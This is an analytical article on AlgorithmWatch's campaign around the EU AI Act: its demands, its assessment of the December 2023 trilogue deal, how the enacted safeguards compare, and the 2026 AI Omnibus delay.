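# AlgorithmWatch's assessment of the December 2023 deal on the EU AI Act

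## What AlgorithmWatch wanted from the AI Act, 2021 to November 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on its main points late on 8 December 2023, and the finished law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, had campaigned on the law since the first draft. In its press release on the agreement, *AI Act deal* (2023), it welcomed several new safeguards, some of which it had demanded for years, and criticised the exceptions to them.

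### The organisation

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It investigates how companies and authorities use automated decision-making, and it lobbies for rules on that use. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* commits it to basing its positions on research and refusing money that would limit its freedom to speak. It is still an advocacy group with a settled outlook, and its stated aims include "freedom instead of surveillance". It judged the AI Act by what the law would do for fundamental rights. Its statements barely mention compliance costs for small firms, which worried several governments.

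Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist by training, co-founded AlgorithmWatch and runs it. Angela Müller has a doctorate in international human rights law, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page. She led the policy and advocacy team during the negotiations, and Nikolett Aszódi was the team's policy manager. In 2022, Aszódi and Müller's *EU rules for AI have some distance to go* used the example of Italian car insurers that charge customers different prices depending on where they were born. The June 2025 version of AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the AI Act, the EU’s new AI rulebook* (2022) lists Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann as Head of Policy.

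### How the Act sorts AI, and how the EU negotiates

The AI Act is a product safety law whose demands rise with risk. It bans the riskiest practices, such as using systems that purposefully manipulate people to their detriment. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's main requirements. The *Joint statement* from Access Now, a digital rights group, gives examples from the original list of high-risk uses: monitoring students, assessing creditworthiness, evaluating job-seekers and deciding who gets welfare benefits. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly requires disclosure, so that people know what they are dealing with. It does not regulate spam filters or photo-editing tools.

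The Act also divides responsibility between two parties. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market. The deployer is any person, company or public authority that uses the system in its own work; private use does not count, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on deployers*. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Early drafts called deployers "users", which could be mistaken for the applicants. The applicants are neither providers nor deployers, and much of AlgorithmWatch's campaign concerned what the law would give people in their position.

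The Commission proposes EU laws, but laws like the AI Act need approval from both the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Each first adopts its own version. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a series of closed talks to agree on a common text, and both institutions formally vote on the result. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, complains in *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* (2023) that the secrecy makes it harder for outside organisations to have a say. The secrecy also gives these organisations a reason to put their demands on record before the talks begin.

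### Objections to the Commission's draft

AlgorithmWatch welcomed the 2021 proposal as an agenda-setting step but doubted that it would achieve its aims. The draft fixed a system's risk level in advance, by type of use. In *Draft AI Act*, a summary of its submission to the Commission, AlgorithmWatch asked instead for a case-by-case impact assessment of every deployed system. It also wanted a public list of all automated decision systems used by public authorities, whatever their risk level, and affordable legal remedies for the people affected.

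AlgorithmWatch made its fuller argument that November, in a statement it drafted with nine other groups and that more than a hundred organisations backed. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) reproduces it. The draft Act placed most duties on providers. The ten groups replied that much of the danger comes from how an organisation uses a system, which the provider cannot fully assess beforehand. An organisation can use the same face-matching software to look for a missing child or to identify people at a demonstration, and the developer will not always know which. The groups therefore wanted the Act to require deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written account of who a system may harm and how, before they start using it.

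The planned EU database of high-risk systems had the same gap, because only providers would register. The public could learn that a product existed, but not who was using it, where or for what purpose. The draft also gave affected people no individual rights and no way to complain. The Commission expected national supervisors to need between 1 and 25 full-time posts per country, which the coalition considered plainly too few.

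The draft banned police from using remote biometric identification, meaning the identification of people at a distance by face or other bodily features, but the ban covered only live use in public spaces and had broad exceptions. The coalition wanted the exceptions removed and the ban extended to private companies and to retrospective searches of recordings, which it thought could be just as harmful. A ban on live identification would not stop police from filming a protest and running the faces through a database the next morning, which would expose the protesters just as much. In November 2022 AlgorithmWatch (2022) pressed the German government on this point on behalf of 24 organisations. The governing parties' coalition treaty had promised to rule out biometric identification in public spaces, but the ban in the Council's latest version still covered only live systems.

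### The Parliament's vote of June 2023

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the technology lawyers' society SCL reported in *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). AlgorithmWatch was mostly delighted. In *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, it applauded a full ban on live biometric identification in public spaces, which had survived a last-minute attempt by right-wing members to weaken it. It also praised two measures that met what it called core demands. Public authorities would have to register their use of high-risk systems, and all deployers of such systems would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public institutions would publish. Müller called this "a great success".

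AlgorithmWatch criticised the Parliament for not banning systems that profile migrants and asylum seekers to judge whether they pose a threat, and for declining to let public interest organisations represent people in complaints. Aszódi nevertheless concluded that the Parliament had gone "much further than the EU Commission and Council".

AlgorithmWatch's praise slightly overstated what the ban would do. It said the ban would effectively protect public spaces from permanent mass surveillance, but the Parliament had left retrospective identification legal under strict conditions. Within a month, AlgorithmWatch was again asking for a ban on both real-time and retrospective identification.

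### The demands of July 2023

As the trilogue began, AlgorithmWatch and twelve other organisations drafted a joint statement to all three institutions. AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations* sets out the demands in three groups, and they are the most complete record of what it wanted from the final law.

The coalition asked for accountability and redress measures because people cannot contest a decision if they do not know that software played a part in it. A welfare claimant who loses a benefit may not know that a program flagged the file, and may lack the money to bring a case alone. Under the coalition's proposals, deployers would publish an impact assessment, involve affected people in preparing it, register the system and notify the people on whom they used it. Those people could then seek information, complain to a national authority and obtain a remedy, with an organisation to represent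 them if they wished. Public interest organisations could also file complaints. The coalition also wanted accessibility rules for all AI systems, and equal duties for EU providers whose products affect people abroad.

The coalition argued that police, border and security agencies tend to aim surveillance systems at people who are already marginalised, and that mistakes in these areas deprive people of their liberty or their chance of asylum. It wanted bans on biometric identification, emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from faces or voices), biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, and every form of predictive policing, including software that forecasts where crime will occur. In *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights*, the digital rights network EDRi says such forecasting tools send officers back to areas that are already heavily watched.

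The Council had meanwhile added a blanket exemption for AI used for national security. AlgorithmWatch had opposed this since at least May 2022, when it warned in *A milestone in the AI Act negotiations* that authorities could deploy many systems under that label. Such an exemption would weaken the Act's bans, because authorities could avoid them by classifying their own systems as national security. Sixteen organisations repeated the objection to the Council on 29 November 2023 in EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023).

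The remaining demands concerned one step in Article 6, the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, any system for a listed use was high-risk. Later drafts added a test in which the provider would judge whether its system posed a "significant" enough risk to fall under the requirements. There is a case for some filter, since a list of uses can also catch trivial tools, such as a program that sorts job applications by date. But the coalition objected to letting providers apply it. A provider has a strong incentive to decide that its system's risk is not significant, since it then avoids most of the law's obligations, and regulators in 27 countries would have to find and dispute these decisions one at a time.

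In 2021, AlgorithmWatch criticised fixed categories and asked for case-by-case assessment, but in 2023 it wanted the fixed list back. The two positions are only just compatible, because the assessment it had proposed would have applied to every system, whereas the new test let a company use its own assessment to exempt itself.

The main demands compare with the two earlier texts as follows.

| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint statement, July 2023 |
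|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Ban for police, with broad exceptions | Full ban | Full ban, for all actors |
| Retrospective identification | No ban | Legal under strict safeguards | Full ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Full ban |
| Predictive policing | No ban | Ban where it profiles people | Full ban, including forecasts about places |
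| Rights impact assessment by deployers | None | All deployers of high-risk systems; public bodies publish | All deployers of high-risk systems; all publish |
| Registration of use | Providers only | Public authorities too | All deployers of high-risk systems, and every system in the public sphere |
| Complaints through an organisation | No | No | Yes |

Accounts differ on how many organisations signed. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) says the group joined 149 others, and AlgorithmWatch and EDRi also give the total as 150. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) wrote in its *Joint Statement* that it was "joining 150" organisations, which would make 151, but ENAR is itself one of the 150. The numbered list that Statewatch published ends at 150 but includes the German association D64 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit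 Law twice each, so it names only 148 different organisations.

### The November dispute over general-purpose models

The joint statement also asked for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that can do many tasks and that other firms build into their products. These models fit badly into a law that sorts systems by use. In April 2023 AlgorithmWatch had endorsed recommendations by a group of researchers that included Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak. The researchers argued that a business building on someone else's model cannot fix flaws introduced in training, so the law must also bind the original developer, who must not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. In endorsing the recommendations, AlgorithmWatch also dismissed warnings that AI might end humanity as a distraction from present harms, but it mostly discussed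 the motives behind the warnings and said very little about whether they were right.

By autumn the dispute threatened the whole law. Spain, which negotiated for the member states as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the talks stalled on 10 November when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, the Parliament's term for such models.

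The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Euractiv obtained and described in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would follow codes of conduct. Sanctions would come only after systematic breaches and a formal analysis of what had gone wrong. Developers would also publish technical data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A Parliament official told Euractiv the paper was "a declaration of war".

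Germany, France and Italy argued that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. This is close to AlgorithmWatch's own complaint in 2021 that harm depends on use. AlgorithmWatch replied on 20 November in an opinion piece, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It argued that providers and deployers should both be responsible for the outcome because both shape it. The provider chooses the training data and the working conditions behind it, and the deployer chooses where to use the model. AlgorithmWatch presumed that the three governments wanted to shield European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and called their willingness to let the law fail "reckless".

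AlgorithmWatch also objected to the Spanish compromise, which reserved the stricter duties for "high-impact" models. It argued that terms like "well above the average" were too vague to apply, and that the rules should be based on a model's effect on society rather than on the model itself. A large model could be safer than a small one, and someone with bad intentions could do a lot of damage with an average one. It also objected that providers could use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what customers did, as long as they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. The text delayed monitoring for systemic risk until models became more powerful, although AlgorithmWatch already saw harm in the use of personal data, the treatment of data workers and the energy consumed.

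The Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the obligations, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes. That text became the basis for further talks, and the next trilogue was due on 6 December.

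## The December 2023 talks and AlgorithmWatch's statement on the deal

The final trilogue opened in Brussels at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ran through the night until 1pm on Thursday. The negotiators met again at 9am on Friday 8 December and reached a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe gives these times, which add up to 37 hours. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, gave the same figure in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), but AlgorithmWatch counted 36.

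### Models on Wednesday, police on Friday

The agenda reportedly had more than 23 items (Liboreiro, 2023, *Marathon talks in Brussels fail to reach deal on EU AI Act*). The overnight session settled the dispute over general-purpose models that had stalled the talks in November. France, Germany and Italy got the codes of conduct they wanted, but alongside binding rules. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the result as close to the Commission's compromise text, with the addition of a duty to report energy consumption, which the Parliament had wanted.

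The bans and the exceptions for police were still unresolved. The Parliament still wanted a full ban on live biometric identification in public. Governments wanted police to be able to use it against crimes such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023). Eunews (2023) reported that by Thursday the Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position. That position included an exception to the ban on sorting people by race, religion or politics, for cases linked to a specific threat.

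The Parliament's side was divided. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* that Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had apparently backed the Council's demands for a time. Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in the Parliament, had apparently done the same. Her party was in government in Spain and wanted to claim a successful end to the talks. The other lead negotiator, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, apparently resisted, and the Parliament eventually answered with a list of counter-demands.

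Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament seemed to have won on AI models and the Council on security. In *Landmark AI Deal*, the think tank CEPA describes a trade in which the Parliament accepted exemptions for military AI and police biometrics in return for bans.

### Protests during the talks

Before the talks ended, AlgorithmWatch issued a press release, *AI Act drama*, accusing the governments of pushing the Parliament to put national security and industry interests before people's rights. It wrote that negotiators had worked for over 20 hours and would resume the next morning, which dates the release to Thursday 7 December. It named three uses that governments apparently wanted to allow: sorting people by sexual preference, reading the emotions of asylum seekers, and identifying protesters from recordings. Müller argued that voters had elected the members of the Parliament to protect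 their rights, and that accepting such a deal would mean "going behind people's back".

AlgorithmWatch also objected to the length of the talks, arguing that nobody should decide on legal norms, especially ones meant to protect people, after negotiating for an afternoon, a night and a morning. Accounts from the room support this. Some negotiators dozed off while others debated live facial scanning, according to *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023). One participant told Reuters, "We need to sleep so we can reassess the texts," as quoted in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

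But delay also had drawbacks. Bloomberg's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Breton did not want a long weekend break because it would give lobbyists more time. The European elections of June 2024 were approaching, and a new Parliament might have reopened the text. The negotiators did get about 20 hours between sessions before they settled the bans, but Friday's session then lasted another 15 hours.

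On Friday AlgorithmWatch joined an open letter urging negotiators not to "trade away our rights". ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, published it with 60 organisations and 26 experts. The later version in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) lists 70 organisations and 34 experts. The signatories called the governments' demands on police AI "extremist" and pointed out that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the EU's data protection authorities backed the Parliament's position on bans. They also objected to letting companies export systems that the EU would ban.

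### What AlgorithmWatch made of the deal

AlgorithmWatch wrote its statement on the deal without a final legal text. Some of the statement's claims describe what the negotiators had agreed, some are judgements, and some concern matters that AlgorithmWatch thought nobody could settle yet.

| Subject | Reported as agreed | AlgorithmWatch's judgement | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Rights impact assessments and public transparency for high-risk systems | "Big wins" that civil society helped secure | Details of the wording |
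| Affected people | A right to an explanation and to complain | Also big wins | Details of the wording |
| Classification | Developers have a say in whether a system is high-risk | A major loophole | Details of the wording |
| Authorities | Exceptions for national security, police and migration | Authorities can often avoid the core provisions | Details of the wording |
| Bans | A longer list than in the 2021 draft, with exceptions | Important, but with ways around them | How much protection they give |
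| General-purpose models | Two tiers of duties | Better than self-regulation, but "rather minimal" | How they work in practice, and whether large companies can evade them |

AlgorithmWatch, which had campaigned for years for the impact assessment and the transparency duties, credited both to the "intense advocacy efforts" of civil society. The European Parliament had taken up both measures in June. Its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, credits MEPs with securing the assessment. Both accounts can be true, but neither establishes how much the campaign changed the result.

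The phrase "public transparency duties" also made the deal sound stronger than it was. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), certain public bodies would have to register their use of high-risk systems. A supermarket chain that buys hiring software would not have to register its use. However, AlgorithmWatch may have understated the right to complain. It mentioned only the people affected, while the Council wrote that any "natural or legal person" could complain to the supervisory authority about a breach, which seems to include organisations like AlgorithmWatch.

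AlgorithmWatch wrote that major loopholes weakened these gains, and the first it named was the developers' say in whether their systems count as high-risk. If a developer can take its system out of that category, the deployer no longer has to do an impact assessment and affected people are no longer owed an explanation. How serious this loophole is depends on what the developer has to do to use it. Agence Europe wrote that suppliers would have to prove that a system posed no significant risk, while AlgorithmWatch wrote only that developers "have a say". The loophole would be much smaller if an authority checked the proof beforehand than if the company decided alone. In the European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe suggested a middle way in which companies could submit a rights impact assessment as evidence that a system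 was not high-risk.

The exceptions for authorities also weaken the safeguards, because they remove some duties for systems that are still classed as high-risk. The Council's own account partly supports this. In urgent cases, police could use a high-risk tool before it had passed its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Council also said that the Act would not affect member states' powers over national security.

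### The bans and their exceptions

AlgorithmWatch welcomed a partial ban on predictive policing and bans on categorising people by sensitive data and on emotion recognition at work and in education, calling these important protections against "the most misguided uses of AI". But it objected that the exceptions "legalized" two such uses: emotion recognition on asylum seekers, and live face recognition in public to search for a suspect.

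"Legalized" is a strong word, since the Commission's 2021 draft had already left room for both uses. AlgorithmWatch was comparing the deal with the Parliament's position, which would have made both illegal. By that measure, the governments had won a lot. Of the three uses AlgorithmWatch had attacked on Thursday, the deal banned sorting people by sexual orientation but left emotion recognition available to border authorities. It also let police search recordings for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. AlgorithmWatch's statement did not mention this last compromise, although the organization had long campaigned on retrospective identification.

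AlgorithmWatch was right that the bans were hard to judge without a text, because the Council and the Parliament described them differently. The Council listed "some cases of predictive policing for individuals" among the banned practices, while the Parliament left predictive policing off its list. The Parliament wrote that police could use live identification to prevent a "specific and present" terrorist threat. The Council's version covered "genuine, present, or foreseeable threats", which could be much wider.

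### Spielkamp on general-purpose models

Under the deal, all providers of general-purpose models would have to publish summaries of their training data and keep technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency. Spielkamp was pleased that large models were "not merely left to self-regulation", but he had also wanted protection for click workers (the people who label training data), stronger rights for individuals, and accountability for every company between the model's developer and its final user.

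Spielkamp also warned that people might now portray these rules as a compromise when they were close to a minimum. The German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023) partly supports this, describing the agreement as largely following Spain's recent proposals and in some respects lighter than the Parliament's position. The stricter tier started at 10^25 computing operations in training. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that only GPT-4 was then known to exceed this, though the Commission could add other models. The German AI Association also disliked the threshold, because the trend was towards smaller models that need less hardware. AlgorithmWatch had made a related objection in November, arguing that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one.

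### Credit and blame

AlgorithmWatch credited the Parliament with the safeguards and blamed the member states for leaving people without protection "where they would need it most". Eunews likewise said the Parliament was the institution that had pushed hardest for democratic safeguards, under intense pressure from the 27 governments. In a later AlgorithmWatch release, Müller called the governments' disproportionate influence "a systemic flaw within EU law-making".

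This division slightly oversimplifies the positions. Some of the Parliament's leaders had apparently leaned towards the Council during the talks, and its negotiators accepted the final deal. The Parliament had also never gone as far on migration as AlgorithmWatch wanted.

Müller's broadest judgement, which did not depend on the final wording, was that the Act "alone will not do the trick". She called it "just one puzzle piece among many" needed to protect rights, democracy and the distribution of power in society, but did not name the others. AlgorithmWatch expected officials to settle important details in technical meetings over the following weeks, and promised to keep up the pressure to prevent "further erosion" of rights.

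### The negotiators' case for the compromise

The Council argued that the law had to preserve the ability of police to use AI "in their vital work" and to keep sensitive operational data confidential. As the talks began, Benifei had said that the Parliament would have to make some concessions on the exceptions governments wanted, but with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". The Parliament's summary of the deal reflects this approach. Police would need a court's approval to use live identification, and could use it only for listed crimes and within limits of time and place. Breton said that the negotiators wanted no "mass surveillance in Europe", and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the exceptions narrow.

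AlgorithmWatch's statement says that police could search a crowd for a suspect, but it mentions none of these conditions, including the need for a judge's prior approval. Although this omission matters, the conditions mainly restrict whom the police may look for and when. To find one suspect in a railway station, a system has to scan the faces of everyone who walks past, with or without a warrant. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told WIRED that live and retrospective identification both "destroy anonymity in public spaces". The two sides disagreed about whether controls on each search are enough or whether the ability to search is itself harmful.

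### Rights groups and industry

AlgorithmWatch judged the deal less harshly than its closest allies did. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) lists nearly the same gains and loopholes, but EDRi considered the safeguards "limited", while AlgorithmWatch saw "big wins". EDRi's policy adviser Sarah Chander called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi also acknowledged that the conditions for live face recognition were narrower than governments had wanted.

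Access Now was even harsher. At the press conference, Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister who negotiated for the Council, had said that the text contained "no loopholes", and Breton had described "a full ban" on remote biometric identification with only three exceptions. In *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, Access Now rejected both claims and called such a ban "a guidebook" for using the technology. It also noticed that employers and schools could apparently still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, an exception AlgorithmWatch had missed. It warned that this could let in "aggression detection" software, some of which labels images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. Access Now pointed out that the Parliament's own Legal Service had issued a damning opinion on letting developers have a say in how their systems are classified.

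AlgorithmWatch was sharper on general-purpose models, which neither EDRi nor Access Now discussed in these reactions.

Industry groups, by contrast, mostly criticised the deal as too strict. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) warns of an exodus of European AI companies, but welcomes the chance for developers to show that a system is not high-risk, the same provision that AlgorithmWatch called a loophole. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, complained that the Act now regulated general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their use, and set most of the duties in law instead of in flexible codes. But Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, said the provisions for smaller firms would strengthen European start-ups (Meyer, *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, 2023).

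Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the deal was balanced, because they were mostly about different things. Companies objected to the rules on models, and rights groups objected to the exceptions for police. The two sides came closest to agreeing that the deal was rushed. BusinessEurope (2023) called the deal a positive step but found it "worrying" that negotiators had rushed such a complex law, and CCIA Europe said that speed had prevailed over quality. CCIA Europe wanted the technical meetings to make "strong improvements" for industry, while AlgorithmWatch was preparing to defend the new safeguards in the same meetings.

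## What became of the safeguards AlgorithmWatch welcomed

The enacted AI Act kept the safeguards that AlgorithmWatch had welcomed in December 2023, but some of them cover fewer organisations than its press release implied. AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with groups including EDRi, Amnesty International and Access Now, was the first detailed comparison with the coalition's demands and appeared that April, shortly before the law's final adoption. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, including the impact assessment, until at least December 2027.

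### Impact assessments

The European Commission's *Article 27*, which gives the official text as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services, and to any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private deployers have no such duty, although the Parliament's version of June 2023 covered every deployer of a high-risk system.

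The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases it may reuse an older assessment or rely on one by the provider. This saves work, but a provider may know little about local conditions, which is why the coalition wanted deployers to do the assessment.

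The joint analysis objected that deployers have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. It also criticized negotiators for removing a requirement to involve affected people and civil society. The first objection is right about Article 27. A city could write down that its software may wrongly stop the benefits of people with irregular incomes, describe how it would correct the mistakes, and start using the software the next day without fixing the problem. Discrimination law would still apply, and human oversight might catch some errors.

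AlgorithmWatch did not list the narrower scope among the three main shortcomings it identified, even though that scope leaves out most private employers. It also wrote that deployers would in principle have to publish a summary of their assessment, but only public authorities and those acting for them must do so, when they register.

### Registration

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register most listed high-risk systems in the EU database before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of them. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a public authority's entry must link to the provider's entry and include summaries of the authority's rights assessment and any data protection assessment. A journalist could therefore find out which city uses a product and what risks the city identified. The 2021 draft would not have allowed this. Police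 and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public.

The coalition said it had persuaded lawmakers to extend transparency duties to deployers, but called the omission of private deployers a "critical issue".

### Complaints and explanations

The coalition wanted a section on the rights of affected persons, but the Act has a short section on remedies instead. Article 85 lets any natural or legal person who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The joint analysis said that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints. This is wrong on the enacted text, because a registered association is a legal person and Article 85 does not require complainants to have suffered harm themselves.

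AlgorithmWatch had better support for its claim that the Act gives people no right to have an organisation represent them. It also doubted that the authorities would enforce the law effectively. The authorities must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision. The EU's data protection law is stronger on both points, since it lets non-profits represent complainants, who can go to court if the authority does not respond.

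The right to an explanation, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers private as well as public deployers. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

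Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, as the coalition had demanded in July 2023. The joint analysis still questioned whether deployers could give meaningful explanations.

### How a provider can take its system out of the high-risk category

Most of these duties depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out the self-classification rule, which a provider applies in this order:

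1. It checks whether the system's intended use is on the list in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and access to public benefits. A listed system is normally high-risk.
2. It checks whether an exception applies. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.
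3. It checks whether the system profiles people. If so, the system is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example their work performance, finances or behaviour.
4. If the exception still applies, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system before putting it on the market. It must show the documentation to national authorities if they ask.

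The provider does not need an authority's prior approval for its conclusion, and has to justify it only if an authority asks. The reports of December 2023 had left this open. If an authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

The joint analysis called the result "a self-regulatory exercise", but mentioned neither the four conditions nor the profiling exception. That exception closes much of the loophole, because many of the systems that worried AlgorithmWatch score or rank individuals. But the provider is also the first to decide whether its system profiles people. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but issued only a draft that spring, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports. Consultation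 on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### Two deployers with similar tools

Suppose a city benefits office buys a tool that scores claimants on whether they seem eligible, and a supermarket chain buys one that scores job applicants. Both uses are on the high-risk list. The table shows the main duties once the postponed rules apply.

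| Duty or right | City benefits office | Supermarket chain | If the provider declares the tool not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the impact on rights | Yes, and send the results to the authority | No | No longer required |
| Register the use | Yes, with a summary of the assessment | No | No longer required, but the provider registers the tool |
| Tell people that the tool is used | Yes | Yes | No longer required by Article 26 |
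| Explain decisions on request | Yes | Yes | No longer required by Article 86 |
| Complaints to the authority | Possible | Possible | Still possible, including about the classification |

The provider's declaration would probably be wrong in both cases, since scoring a claimant or an applicant is profiling. A program that only checks whether a form is complete would be much more likely to qualify for the exception. But the city and the chain would probably rely on the declaration, and the people scored would have little reason to suspect a mistake. The provider's entry in the EU database might be the only public clue.

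### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

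The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, which tell providers how to show that they comply, were not ready, and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the law's preamble, keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly. The European Commission had first proposed to start the rules once standards were available, with the same dates as the latest start for the listed uses, but the final law fixed the dates. Industry had pushed for a longer delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter that asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules.

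In *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of another joint analysis, AlgorithmWatch argued that the EU should have finished the standards and supported enforcement instead of reopening the law, and criticised the lack of a proper impact assessment of the changes. Employers, schools and public services are already using these systems, so the delay leaves people without the promised protection for longer. AlgorithmWatch also warned that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent that lets powerful companies treat the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it.

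The Commission's case for delay is reasonable for the technical requirements, because a small company can hardly prove that its software is accurate and robust enough if nobody has settled how to measure this. The case is much weaker for the fundamental rights impact assessment. A city can write down whom its benefits software might harm without an engineering standard. It needs at most the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, is supposed to provide. The Omnibus postponed the assessment along with the technical requirements. It also let deployers copy or cite relevant parts of their data protection assessments, which avoids duplicate work without removing any required content.

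The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The Act's high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt too. If the supermarket chain's hiring tool is on sale by November 2027 and its design never changes significantly, the rules may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the city's tool would get less than three extra years.

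AlgorithmWatch and its allies did succeed on one point. The Commission had wanted to drop registration for systems that providers classify as not high-risk, which would have left almost no public record of companies using the exception. Parliament and Council kept the duty, as Pinsent Masons reported, but shortened the entry. Providers must still give their name, the system's purpose and the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why the condition is met or list the countries where the system is available. Parliament and Council called the shorter entry more proportionate and pointed out that authorities can still request the full assessment. Outsiders cannot request it, so a researcher may learn that a company calls its tool "preparatory" without being able to find out why.

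AlgorithmWatch also objected to moving AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law. It argued that such systems can affect how fast people work and how they are monitored, as well as their physical safety. The concern is plausible, although the Act separately lists software for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk. A further change allows more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The Omnibus permits this only when it is strictly necessary and other data will not do, but AlgorithmWatch feared that the exception would become normal. The Omnibus also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

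### Which safeguards apply in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the classification rule, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers, so nobody has to do an impact assessment yet. It did not postpone Articles 49, 85 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

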